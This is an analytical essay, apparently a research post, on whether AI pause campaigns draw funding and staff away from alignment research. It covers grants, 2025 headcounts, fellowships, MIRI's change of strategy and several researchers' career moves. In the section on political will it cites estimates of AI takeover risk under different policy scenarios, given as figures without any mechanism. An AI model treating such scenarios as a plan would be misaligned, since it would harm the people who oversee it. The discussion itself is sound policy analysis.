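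By Green-Lowe's count, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff and 20 events in under two years, with the equivalent of about six full-time workers on average. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills, but none of those bills passed. It endorsed about a dozen other bills, and was the only listed endorser of one to help laboratories that sell synthetic DNA check their customers. The former employee thinks nobody really knows how much difference the group made. CAIP was still building relationships that it hoped to use in a crisis.

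Green-Lowe argued that people worried about AI spend too much on research and too little on advocacy, and he partly blamed institutional problems among funders. The former employee gave several reasons for this imbalance. The major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, which may lead them to favour work they understand. More than ten fellowships train researchers, while none trains people specifically for AI safety advocacy. Funders also like quick, concrete results. That last complaint fits CAIP badly, since it could show 406 meetings and a model law, though not a new law.

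The same colleague later gave more weight to CAIP's own failings. While preparing an account of the closure, they heard from several people who knew the funders that the problem was mainly CAIP itself rather than prejudice against advocacy. The group had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. None of the people consulted thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

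Green-Lowe's appeal, written before the closure, contains some of the same history. Much of the original team quit soon after CAIP made its first professional hires. CAIP had no fundraiser until October 2024, so he wrote the grant applications himself while drafting legislation and managing staff. The organization reached its full size of ten only in January 2025, a few months before the appeal.

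CAIP's case is therefore weak evidence of prejudice against advocacy. Its tax status, its blunt warnings about catastrophe and its staffing problems could each have put a funder off. Coefficient did fund Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also lobbies on AI but had experienced policy staff and a broader agenda that included present-day harms. This suggests that Coefficient didn't rule out funding all lobbying groups, but it doesn't show how much better management or a milder message mattered.

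A large donor could have afforded to fund CAIP. At $200,000 per person, its final team of ten would have cost $2 million a year, about 0.6% of what Coefficient committed to AI in 2025. SFF funded CAIP more than once, but that was not enough to keep it open. PauseAI US received several speculation grants from SFF in 2024 but nothing from the main round, which left it with money only until the end of that year.

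### Whether other donors fill the gap

Good Ventures wants other donors to fund the work it leaves unfunded. Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that his colleagues advised more than 20 other philanthropists and had, in one year, moved tens of millions of dollars from them to work on catastrophic risks. Work that Good Ventures prefers not to fund can therefore get money from other donors, but this doesn't show that any pause group has done so.

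Longview Philanthropy is the most promising alternative funder for advocacy in general. Longview says that its AI team supported "underfunded priority areas such as U.S. policy advocacy" in 2025, but it does not name the recipients or give an amount. Its public Emerging Challenges Fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors that year and made six grants. The policy grants funded work such as training people for government and talks between the United States and China about AI and arms control, which is quite different from campaigning.

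Longview's private funds, for people who give more than $100,000, are harder to assess because Longview sends reports on them only to donors. This privacy lets it support riskier or confidential projects. These could include a pause campaign, but an outside supporter of Longview's Frontier AI Fund expects its money to go to 501(c)(3) groups.

Small pooled funds are unlikely to fund much more pause advocacy. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund that will concentrate on technical safety and governance. The new fund will accept applications from anyone, in the hope of finding projects its staff would not have thought to ask for. A local campaign group might benefit if the fund counts campaigning as governance.

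Among donors whose gifts are public, FLI currently gives the most to pause advocacy, through its grants to PauseAI and PauseAI US. If FLI stopped funding them, Coefficient would probably not replace the grants, and it is not known whether Longview would.

### The effect on research money

Only donors willing to fund both pause advocacy and research can shift money between them. If Coefficient turns down every pause group, PauseAI and ControlAI could not have drawn any of its $351 million away from research in 2025. Its two responsible innovation grants fund other advocacy, and up to $3 million a year of that money might otherwise have gone to research.

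Coefficient's preference for research can also reduce how much research loses when another donor funds a campaign instead. Suppose FLI gives $1 million to a campaign rather than a laboratory, and the laboratory asks Coefficient to replace the money. If Coefficient supplies $800,000 that would otherwise have gone to global health, research loses only $200,000. If FLI had chosen the laboratory, the campaign would have had no similar donor to ask. A donor who values research and campaigning equally therefore has a reason to favour the campaign.

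The switch from global health is possible because Coefficient compares causes as well as projects. EA Funds notes that Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to the charities recommended by GiveWell, a global health evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion. But if the $800,000 came from another research team's grant, research as a whole would still lose the full $1 million.

Some research groups can't rely on Coefficient in this way. Habryka wrote in 2024 that METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and the Alignment Research Center had mostly avoided Coefficient's money because of conflicts of interest, and so had absorbed a very large part of what other donors gave. A grant from Tallinn to a campaign is more likely to hurt a group like METR than one like Redwood Research, which can draw on a much larger funder.

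Cutting Coefficient's research budget would not help campaigners unless Coefficient also became willing to fund them. If it did fund them, research would probably lose little money, because PauseAI's largest proposed budget, $3.5 million, is about 0.35% of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026. Research might lose more from the staff time needed to check a federation of volunteer groups, since staff could spend those hours on a research grant many times the size.

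## How far the two workforces overlap

By the best available count, alignment researchers outnumbered the staff of the pause groups by more than ten to one in 2025. Even if every campaigner had left a research job, research would have lost only about one worker in twenty. Who the campaigners are matters more than their number, because the loss could still be serious if they were the researchers who are hardest to replace.

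### The 2025 headcount

The often-repeated figures of about 600 technical and 500 other AI safety workers come from a count published in September 2025. Its author used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. The estimates are in full-time equivalents, so two half-time posts count as one. The same author estimated that there were 300 technical workers and 100 others in 2022.

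| Kind of work | Full-time equivalents, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 620 | 56% |
| Advocacy | 79 | 7% |
| Other non-technical work, mainly governance | 410 | 37% |

The advocacy row is the total for the nine groups labeled as advocacy in the count. PauseAI has 20 of these workers, ControlAI 10 and MIRI 5, which makes 35. FLI has another 10.

These numbers are rough. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40, so the technical total is probably at least 10 too high. Other errors make the total too low. The count includes 10 technical workers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number at about 18 and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. The same researcher objected that counting AI safety organisations misses academics who study safety elsewhere, and the author agreed. In the non-technical list,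 a member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence guessed that only about a quarter of its 25 listed workers dealt with the relevant questions.

The 20 workers listed for PauseAI can't all have been paid staff. Da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI had hired two contractors by the time of its first training conference in 2025. They also describe a leadership team of around twenty then, most of them presumably volunteers, and the 20 listed workers may include that team. PauseAI US had three employees in mid-2026, according to one of them. The two contractors, the three PauseAI US employees, ControlAI's ten and MIRI's five add up to only 20 paid campaigners, though ControlAI may have grown since.

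Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. A review of AI safety hiring from spring 2026 listed such a count among the things its author most wanted to see. In the 2025 count, the technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year. At that rate, it would now number around 750, though this year's jump in funding could have pushed it higher.

### Three governance researchers for every advocate

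Governance researchers also outnumber advocates, though by much less. In 2025 Green-Lowe, then head of CAIP, counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent governance researchers and 55.75 advocates in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to one. He rounds it down to three to one in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts urging the field to put more money and people into advocacy. He left out technical alignment researchers, so his ratio can't be used to compare alignment research with advocacy.

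Green-Lowe worked from organisations' websites and LinkedIn. He counted anyone with a title such as researcher, fellow or policy analyst as a researcher, and anyone in government relations, communications or engagement as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did. He included people who seemed to favour some active governance of AI, whether or not they worried about extinction.

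Several of his exclusions affect the result:

- He left out CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. If all ten counted as advocates, the ratio would fall to 3.1.
- He left out the 22 people at Epoch AI because they mostly forecast AI progress. Counting them as researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0.
- He left out posts aimed at other countries, including 64 research posts at three British organisations. Adding those would raise the ratio to 4.8, close to the five to one that his former colleague thought realistic. But 20 of the 64 are at Apollo Research, which the global headcount lists as technical, and a fair comparison would add European advocates too.
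- He left out government employees, most professors, full-time students, and anyone at an organisation devoted to field-building, recruitment, fundraising or conferences.

He kept the list of names private because some groups prefer not to advertise that they work on AI risk, so outsiders can't easily check his borderline cases. But the global headcount gives a similar result. Excluding its three government bodies, it has about four other non-technical workers for each advocate.

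One objection is that many researchers also brief politicians. Green-Lowe replied that if all 200 spent a tenth of their time on it, at half the effectiveness of a professional, they would add the equivalent of ten advocates. The ratio of researchers to advocates would then be 180 to 65, or 2.8 to one. He thinks part-timers are less effective because full-time advocates can practise a pitch, watch how politicians react and improve it. A governance grantmaker interviewed for the 2026 hiring review doubted that experience helps as much, arguing that feedback in policy work is so weak and slow that even full-time advocates learn little about which of their actions worked.

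Green-Lowe's larger claim is that the ratio should be reversed. He argues that governance research changes what AI companies do only if advocates take it to politicians, so a paper's value depends on how many advocates there are to use it. He ranks work by its distance from changing the companies' incentives. Passing a law is at level 0, lobbying at level 1, drafting a bill at level 2, commenting on someone else's proposal at level 3 and general theory at level 4. One reader who praised the post did not accept these levels.

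The argument is persuasive for papers that don't recommend anything to a particular audience, but weaker for research that reaches decision-makers without a lobbyist. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a growing number of requests for advice from AI companies and governments. The global headcount also includes 85 non-technical workers in government bodies, who can use research directly.

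If the field took Green-Lowe's advice, most of the new advocates would come from governance research. Moving 50 of the 202.5 governance researchers he counts into advocacy would cut the ratio of researchers to advocates to about 1.4 to one without taking anyone from alignment research.

### Where research fellows go

Fellowships have become the usual way into alignment research. MATS, which trains people in Berkeley and London, grew from 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 to about 120 in summer 2026, and it now runs three cohorts a year. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. An AI screen removed those who clearly fell short, the best 600 or so applied to particular mentors, and the mentors ranked them (MATS, 2026). About 480 of those 600 therefore got no offer.

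MATS reports that it has trained 446 fellows over four years, that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. The 80% figure is hard to verify. In a 2025 alumni survey, about 95% of the 106 people in the breakdown by cohort reported working at an AI safety organisation, but the survey's written summary gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. The survey was also voluntary, and alumni with good jobs were probably more likely to respond.

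Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI. Clay estimated that about 80% were still in AI safety, but called the figures directional because they rested partly on quick personal judgments. Another 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. That is nearly as many people as PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI have combined, according to the headcount, so non-safety jobs at these companies may well draw more trained fellows away from safety research than pause campaigns do.

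None of these figures separates technical, governance and advocacy jobs. The programmes name no pause group among their fellows' employers, but they would naturally pick the most impressive examples. Records of people who took more than one fellowship give a better idea of how often people move between these kinds of work. Clay found that 13 people had done both MATS and SPAR, another research programme, and 13 had done both GovAI and ERA, a fellowship with many governance fellows. Only four had done both MATS and Talos, a European policy programme. MATS and GovAI were not among the ten pairs with the most fellows in common, so at most four people had done both. These numbers understate the movement, because MATS has policy tracks of its own and a fellow can change direction without changing programme.

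Policy fellowships lead mostly to research institutes, companies and government. GovAI's three-month programme took a record 74 people in 2025, and alumni of its programmes went to organisations including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes one graduate who worked at the United Nations and GovAI before taking a job in AI governance at Microsoft. Some programmes supply both governance and technical organisations. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists alumni at GovAI and at Timaeus, a technical research group. About 15 to 20 programmes prepare people for policy and governance, and they probably produce several hundred graduates a year.

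The hiring review projected that research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If the technical workforce grows by 21%, it will gain about 130 posts. This comparison exaggerates the surplus of candidates, because some people take two fellowships, others go back to university, and many will work on governance or in companies that the headcount did not include. But junior candidates clearly far outnumber junior research posts, so a new graduate who joins a campaign is unlikely to leave a research post empty.

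### Training for advocates

The former CAIP employee claimed that no fellowship trains advocates. An organiser replied that their group had run an AI Safety Advocacy Fellowship that year, with promising results. The former employee hadn't known about it and welcomed it, though it seemed to cover a broader kind of advocacy that included journalism, with one week on policymakers and grassroots campaigning. The claim was wrong as stated, but one new course does little to change the imbalance.

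Campaign groups also train their own people. PauseAI's Brussels conference in early 2026 drew around 80 people from 15 countries. Within weeks, some of them had founded a Belgian group, held large events in Czechia and started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for negligence over AI risk. A conference can produce organisers cheaply and quickly, but it can't offer the months of supervision that a research fellow gets.

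The MATS stipend is also about 25 times as large as PauseAI's. MATS gives its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing. PauseAI set out to raise €21,000 to give at least ten volunteers €175 a month each during 2026. Nobody is likely to turn down MATS for PauseAI's stipend, which lets someone who already has an income volunteer a few more hours.

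MATS and GovAI may soon train more people who could be useful to a campaign, though neither has announced a track for campaigners. MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders, and GovAI plans to adapt its programmes to careers outside research and policy.

### Who could have done the other job

For its empirical research track, MATS gives each applicant a combined score:

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

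MATS bases half of the technical score on machine-learning engineering, 30% on software engineering and 20% on mathematics. It also multiplies the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience is far from their preferred mentors' work. An organiser with full marks for soft skills and zero for everything else would get 15% of the available points.

Advocacy jobs call for almost the opposite traits. Green-Lowe thinks the best advocates are extroverts who enjoy keeping up with many strangers and quickly sense how they feel. He considers these traits uncommon among people who chose a life of reading and writing. Policy employers also want people who know how a legislature works, have contacts in more than one party and can accept partial wins. Some posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a move to Washington or Brussels. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's appeal,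 a technical AI safety researcher apologised for suggesting a change to the campaigners without helping to make it, giving as the reason that the researcher did not mix well with neurotypical people.

Green-Lowe thinks many researchers could learn to do advocacy. He argues that six months of retraining is worthwhile if a field has plenty of researchers and hardly any advocates. That may be right for someone who writes about liability law and would have to learn how to talk to a congressional aide. The switch would be harder for someone who studies the internals of neural networks. Moving from advocacy to research is harder still, because an advocate without a technical background may need years to become a useful alignment researcher.

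Most of PauseAI's volunteers seem to come from outside the pool of potential researchers. One founding director of PauseAI Australia is a maths teacher who says he has "no technical skills" and no capital, and considers writing to politicians the most useful thing he can do. Another volunteer there, who works in IT automation, spent about six hours on his first email to a politician. He feels unsuited to advocacy by temperament and skill, but does it because so few others do. Other volunteers work in law and risk management. This is a small sample, and people who write long comments on a forum about AI risk are probably more technical than the average volunteer.

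PauseAI gets about 200 volunteer applications a month, or 2,400 a year if that rate continues. MATS makes offers to about 5.5% of its applicants. If PauseAI's applicants were equally qualified, around 130 a year could get an offer from MATS. That is surely far too high, since people apply to MATS because they have some research ability. If PauseAI's applicants were a tenth as likely to succeed, the number would be 13. The maths teacher estimates that about half of those who join PauseAI in Australia care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. If the same is true elsewhere, six or seven people a year could have done alignment research and might have wanted to.

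The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the real number could easily be three times higher or lower. But even 20 such people would take very little away from research. Most volunteers give only their spare time, so those capable of research could do it as well. If all 20 had won places at MATS, they would mostly have displaced other applicants, because the number of mentors limits the size of a cohort.

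### The people both sides need

People who hire for AI safety organisations told MATS in interviews that the field's rapid growth had left it short of senior researchers. Organisations had too few experienced staff to supervise newcomers, so they hired only people who could already work with little help, which held back talented junior researchers. According to the hiring review, recent advances in AI are moving demand further towards experienced people. A campaign that recruits one senior researcher may therefore also deprive research of the juniors that person would have supervised. MATS cautions that the interviews are impressions rather than a quantitative study, and that only a few covered governance, so they are a poor guide to how badly advocacy groups need the same people.

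Policy staff with technical training are also in demand on both sides. Someone who understands how to test a model for dangerous abilities can run the tests, write a standard for them or explain to a minister why they matter. The UK AI Security Institute employs people to run tests and write standards, and the 2025 headcount lists 50 technical workers and 25 governance workers there. ControlAI and MIRI need people who can explain the tests to ministers. The hiring review found strong demand for people who combine technical and policy skills, and for experienced political operators, but its evidence on governance was thin and partly unpublished.

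Managers can move between the two kinds of work even without technical training. MATS's research managers include a former US diplomat, an actuary and a data analyst who spent seven years with a baseball team. Green-Lowe is now one of them and helps fellows increase the impact of their policy and governance research. Few people know the field well and can also run a growing organisation's finances, hiring and contracts, and several groups have struggled to find them. The operations director PauseAI hopes to hire could probably do the same job at a research group. According to the hiring review, a good head of operations can allow an organisation to take on several more researchers. Losing one to a campaign could therefore hurt research more than losing a junior scientist.

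Founders are probably the scarcest of all, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. MATS reports that mentors who assessed 56 fellows from the winter 2023–24 cohort thought 41% could get a job on an AI company's safety team, but only 16%, about nine people, could found a research organisation. Starting a campaign group takes some of the same skills, such as fundraising, hiring and setting a direction. A founder with a research background also has more credibility with politicians. Fournes, who runs PauseAI, worked in deep learning for about ten years.

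Senior people don't always have to choose between pause advocacy and research. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the keynote at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament and kept his academic job. In Germany, 152 professors signed a PauseAI statement calling on the government to support red lines for AI, which probably took each of them a few minutes.

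## Researchers who left for policy and campaigning

MIRI is the clearest case of an alignment research group that became a campaign group, so it is the best place to check whether campaigning takes money and people from research. Its leaders gave up on their main research programme in 2020, more than two years before they turned to politicians and the public, so the move to campaigning did not cause that programme to end.

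### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI had changed direction before. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities that took existential risk seriously. In 2013 it took up agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised agent would reason and act. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to a set of alignment projects that involved much more engineering. In December 2020, Soares wrote that this work had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan while supporting research on a smaller scale.

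In January, MIRI (2024) said it had new priorities because its leaders had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope in outreach. Officials and the public had reacted to warnings about extinction better than MIRI's leaders expected. An article by Yudkowsky was *TIME*'s most-visited page for a week in 2023, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday was. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but considered it more likely to succeed than any other approach.

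According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the goal is a halt long enough for the world to find "some realistic path forward". Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect today's alignment research to provide that path. They think people should first find ways to make humans more intelligent, then leave alignment to those humans. A pause for that purpose would help current alignment researchers only incidentally.

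One staff member dissented in the same announcement. They supported a short-term push on policy, but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the long run, especially technical work that regulators could use in safety standards. They also expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from new regulation within one to three years.

### The team that left

At the end of June 2024, MIRI's agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, left to continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Yudkowsky and Soares, who had set the team up, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in the time available. Senior staff had considered giving the team a new focus, or making it a separate group with its own restricted funding and only administrative support from MIRI, but decided against both.

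The second option is good evidence about motive. If MIRI had dropped the team to free money for campaigning, it could have saved nearly as much by letting the team raise its own funds. MIRI was not short of money either. In December, MIRI (2024) projected year-end reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years, and said it had no urgent need for more. One observer argued from those reserves that MIRI could have kept funding technical research but had judged it not worth the cost.

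The new strategy may still have affected the timing. MIRI kept supporting agent foundations in 2021 and 2022, when it had no better plan, and let the team go once it found one. When a critic asked what a pause was for if nobody used the extra time to solve the problem, an employee of MIRI (2024) replied that the leadership wasn't hopeful enough about agent foundations to keep funding it, though the employee thought the work was worth having. MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research and expected to sponsor more.

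At least one member of the team lost research time and income. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and that grant applications and job hunting then took more. On the advice of people inside and outside MIRI, he planned to continue roughly the same research into when an AI that can rewrite itself would keep the properties that make it safe. He had no grant at that point and was asking readers for monthly donations.

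Supporters set up a body called AFFINE to raise money for several of the former staff, but it received only small amounts from SFF. One of those supporters had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, but after talking to the team concluded that researchers would be better off setting their own agendas than working for an organisation that didn't believe in the project. Someone else thought independence might help with fundraising, since some donors who would fund the mathematics disagree with MIRI's politics.

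The agent foundations work lost its host institution and some months of research. Its researchers lost their salaries, but they didn't become campaigners. Yudkowsky and Soares, the two best-known people who did, had already lost faith in their own research programme. Staying out of campaigning would not have restored that faith, though they might have found another line of research or supervised someone else's.

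### MIRI's budget and donors

MIRI's spending did not stay level as its work changed, according to its year-end updates (most recently MIRI, 2025), so it did not simply move its research budget into campaigning.

| Year | Spending | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Alignment research, with MIRI's largest team |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Reduced research while looking for a new plan |
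| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Hiring for communications and governance |
| 2025 | $7.1 million (approximate) | A book, public appearances and treaty proposals |
| 2026 | $8 million (median projection) | Expansion of the same work |

MIRI's spending fell by $2.3 million when it cut back its research, and rose again as it hired people for the new work. So for about two years, MIRI saved most of the money it had been spending on the abandoned research.

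Some of those savings later paid for advocacy. MIRI says that major support in 2020 and 2021 let it go six years without a fundraiser, so someone who gave in 2020 to support alignment research may have helped pay for a book tour. Under the displacement formula, little of this was new money, because the donors had already given it to an AI safety group. Whether research lost that money depends on what MIRI would otherwise have done with it. Its leaders could have granted it to other laboratories, but they thought the whole field, not just MIRI, was progressing far too slowly to prevent disaster.

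MIRI's 2026 budget includes about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which is mostly governance research. MIRI says it still does a small amount of alignment work in-house. Its communications team has about seven full-time staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, while the 2025 headcount listed five people for all of MIRI. Even if the full $8 million would otherwise have gone to alignment research, it is about 1.6% of the roughly $510 million that philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025.

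MIRI warned in both 2024 and 2025 that it didn't know how many funders of its alignment research would also pay for communications and policy. Its fundraiser at the end of 2025 was the first real test. MIRI sought $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching funds from SFF. It received just over $1.8 million from donors and the full match, for a total of around $3.4 million, or 57% of the $6 million target. Together with the $10 million MIRI already had in reserve, this would cover about 20 months at the projected rate of spending.

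Donors gave MIRI only about 40% of what it had asked for. Some of its old supporters may have stayed away because they preferred research, but there is no public record of who gave and who didn't. MIRI also hadn't held a fundraiser since 2019, so it might have struggled to reach its target with any strategy.

### Foundational work was already losing ground

MIRI changed its strategy while alignment researchers more widely were moving from theory to experiments on real AI systems. If that move explains why agent foundations research declined, campaigning is less to blame.

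A genealogy of the field published in 2026 appears to show the move. Its author logged 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, such as new organisations, papers and grants, and sorted them into 18 research directions. The "foundations and strategy" family covers agent foundations, forecasting, the study of how to give AI human values, and broad thinking about global risks. This family's share of events fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety's share rose to about 60%.

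Those percentages are based on very few events. The first period contains nine events over nine years, and six of them (67%) are foundational. The last contains 82 over two and a half years, not counting grants, and about five of them (6%) are foundational. By this measure, foundational work didn't shrink and may even have sped up, while everything else grew. The author also warns that the counts depend on how thoroughly each period was searched, and the recent years got far more attention.

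The genealogy's academic paper counts are better evidence of growth in empirical work. A search for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, found 69 papers in 2021 and 657 in 2025. Counting papers this way is nearly useless for agent foundations, because researchers worked on it for years before the name became common in titles and abstracts. The author treats all explanations of why research directions rose or fell as interpretation.

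Work on agent foundations had already slowed before MIRI made advocacy a priority. MIRI moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. Around 2020, it became clear that strong AI would probably come from large neural networks, which agent foundations had mostly ignored. The genealogy suggests that donors then found abstract theory less convincing. The log has only one event in agent foundations after 2021, which is MIRI's own change of strategy in 2024.

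Theorists also disagreed about which theoretical work was worth doing. One commenter agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that the work MIRI had funded probably wouldn't yield much, but remained optimistic about several other mathematical approaches. Most of these had not originated at MIRI, so closing a team there did not stop them.

### Six people who moved

The best-known career moves are more varied than the steady flow from alignment research into campaigning that news about "safety researchers" who quit often suggests.

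| Person | Earlier work | Later work | Loss to alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Larsen | Alignment research | Center for AI Policy | One researcher |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment research | US AI Safety Institute | One senior researcher, at least in part |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research at OpenAI | Forecasting and public warnings | Little or none |
| Miles Brundage | Head of a policy team at OpenAI | AI policy outside the company | None |
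| Maxime Fournes | Deep learning | PauseAI | None |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Left in September 2026 | Too early to tell |

Larsen is the clearest case of a researcher who became an advocate. In 2022 he co-wrote an essay arguing that more people should work on "buying time" instead of technical research. Many readers replied that outreach backfires when done badly, and that people would probably do it badly. Larsen still helped start the Center for AI Policy, which ran out of money in 2025. By then he had joined Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, and he did not return to alignment research.

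Christiano's move was probably a greater loss to research. He had helped develop the method of training AI systems on human judgments of their answers, which is now standard across the industry. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated AI systems. Few people could replace someone that senior, but he left for a government job rather than a campaign, and testing AI systems is itself technical work. His move therefore gives critics a much weaker example than a move to PauseAI would have.

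Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He now leads the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI development could go wrong. He had worked mainly on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, so his subject changed less than his employer and audience did.

Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, described Brundage as a long-serving safety researcher. Brundage's team was responsible for thinking about policies for OpenAI and for society. Someone counting safety departures from headlines would record him as a loss to research, although he didn't do alignment research.

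Fournes came to PauseAI from deep learning, the technology behind modern AI systems. Most people who work on deep learning don't study AI safety, so his move took an engineer from the AI industry rather than from safety research. PauseAI would count that as a tiny benefit.

Coxon left Anthropic only last month. His departure will be a loss to alignment research if he worked on alignment there and doesn't take it up again elsewhere. His resignation, even if it was a protest, doesn't mean he has joined a campaign.

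Famous cases are a poor guide to how often researchers move into policy or campaigning. Journalists notice people who leave prominent companies, but they rarely notice a junior researcher who joins a lobbying group, or one who considers it and stays. They also miss moves in the other direction, such as Green-Lowe's move from the Center for AI Policy to MATS, although he was not an alignment researcher returning to his old work.

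The biggest documented disruption of an alignment team in this period came in May 2024, when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after both leaders left. It had nothing to do with pause groups. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but one of the leaders, Jan Leike, complained that the team had struggled to get enough and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* named eight other people who left afterwards. Leike went on to lead alignment work at Anthropic, so the field lost far less than OpenAI did.

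### Campaigning without leaving

Researchers can also support a campaign while keeping their jobs. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". Even if each of them spent an hour reading it and deciding whether to sign, that would total about two thirds of one person's working year.

If the technical AI safety workforce is now around 750, at least 350 of the signatories, or about a third, can't have been alignment researchers. The true number must be much higher, because many of the 750 work for non-profits, universities and governments. People who build AI systems can therefore make a campaign more credible without taking anything away from alignment research.

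Signing a statement could still affect research by damaging relations with an employer, and companies have ways to discourage criticism. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that people leaving OpenAI had to accept a lifelong ban on criticising the company or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the ban. Employees who stay in their jobs keep their access to managers and to the most advanced systems, which makes them useful to a campaign but also gives them more to lose.

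People outside the AI companies can combine research and policy work more openly. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, contributed to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 and that depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. MIRI's governance researchers brief officials themselves. This work takes some of their research time, which a count of career moves would not include.

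### The argument that political will is the bottleneck

In the summer of 2026, the head of a French think tank argued in detail that AI safety is short of political will, not research, and that some technical people should therefore switch to advocacy. He admitted a conflict of interest, since his organisation does advocacy. He still listed several kinds of research he wanted more of. AI safety leaders surveyed that February also ranked advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities.

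His starting point is that companies and governments don't apply the safety measures they already know about. The organisation SaferAI gave Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, 35% for risk management. A company that copied the best practices in the industry would score 59%. Governments still don't require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, although experts have recommended it for years. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has similarly said that about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably deal with much of the problem.

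This is the strongest part of the argument, at least for systems close to today's. Companies could close the gap between 35% and 59% if they were willing, since each of the practices involved is already in use at some company. The remaining 41 points would need practices that no company has adopted, and some of those may need research first. One reader recalled that Shlegeris's list was meant for AI around human level, not for superintelligence. The think tank's head accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but replies that basic measures such as reporting incidents would at least show when current methods start to fail.

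He then used Greenblatt's estimates of what political will could achieve. Under "Plan D", which is close to the present situation, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to make its systems safe, and Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45%. Under "Plan A", a strong international agreement with real enforcement slows development, and the original estimate was 7%. Greenblatt replied that he now expected a significantly smaller reduction in risk, which depended heavily on how well governments carried out the plan, and the author changed the figure to 19%.

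Even the revised estimates would make Plan A very valuable. But they compare outcomes with and without Plan A, while a researcher thinking of switching needs to know how much one more advocate would raise the chance of getting it. If 100 researchers switched and raised that chance from 5% to 6%, the risk would fall by about a quarter of a percentage point. Greenblatt's estimates don't show whether those researchers could have achieved more in their laboratories. Part of Plan A's benefit also comes from giving technical researchers time to finish and apply their work.

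Another premise is that most of the 100 to 1,000 people whose views matter most have never had a serious conversation about extinction. The evidence is partly the author's own experience of meetings, which outsiders can't check. He also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that less than 1% mentioned existential risk. A reader searched for the broader idea of losing control of AI and found it in 108 submissions, or 7%. The author accepted that figure but pointed out that losing control isn't the same as extinction. On either count, most submissions didn't mention the dangers that worry pause campaigners, though some of their writers may have known the arguments and rejected them.

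About 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. The number has doubled roughly every five and a half months. Advocates can take this growth as a sign that their work is effective. A sceptic could say that members are responding to AI itself and would have noticed it without more lobbyists.

The evidence on persuasion is also mixed for researchers thinking of switching. The author cites experiments by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation shifted people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small amount. He concludes that politicians need to hear the same message many times from independent people, so the field needs many more advocates. But the same finding implies that a researcher who switches should expect little from each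 meeting. A more hopeful example is ControlAI, where one employee brought together Canadian members of parliament from several parties, which led to hearings on superintelligence.

He also argues that AI will soon take over much of research but not the work of building agreement between people, so human effort will matter more in advocacy. If he is right, the case for switching grows stronger each year. It is weakest for senior researchers, whose work AI may automate last because they decide what is worth studying and check the results.

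### Who should switch, and who should stay

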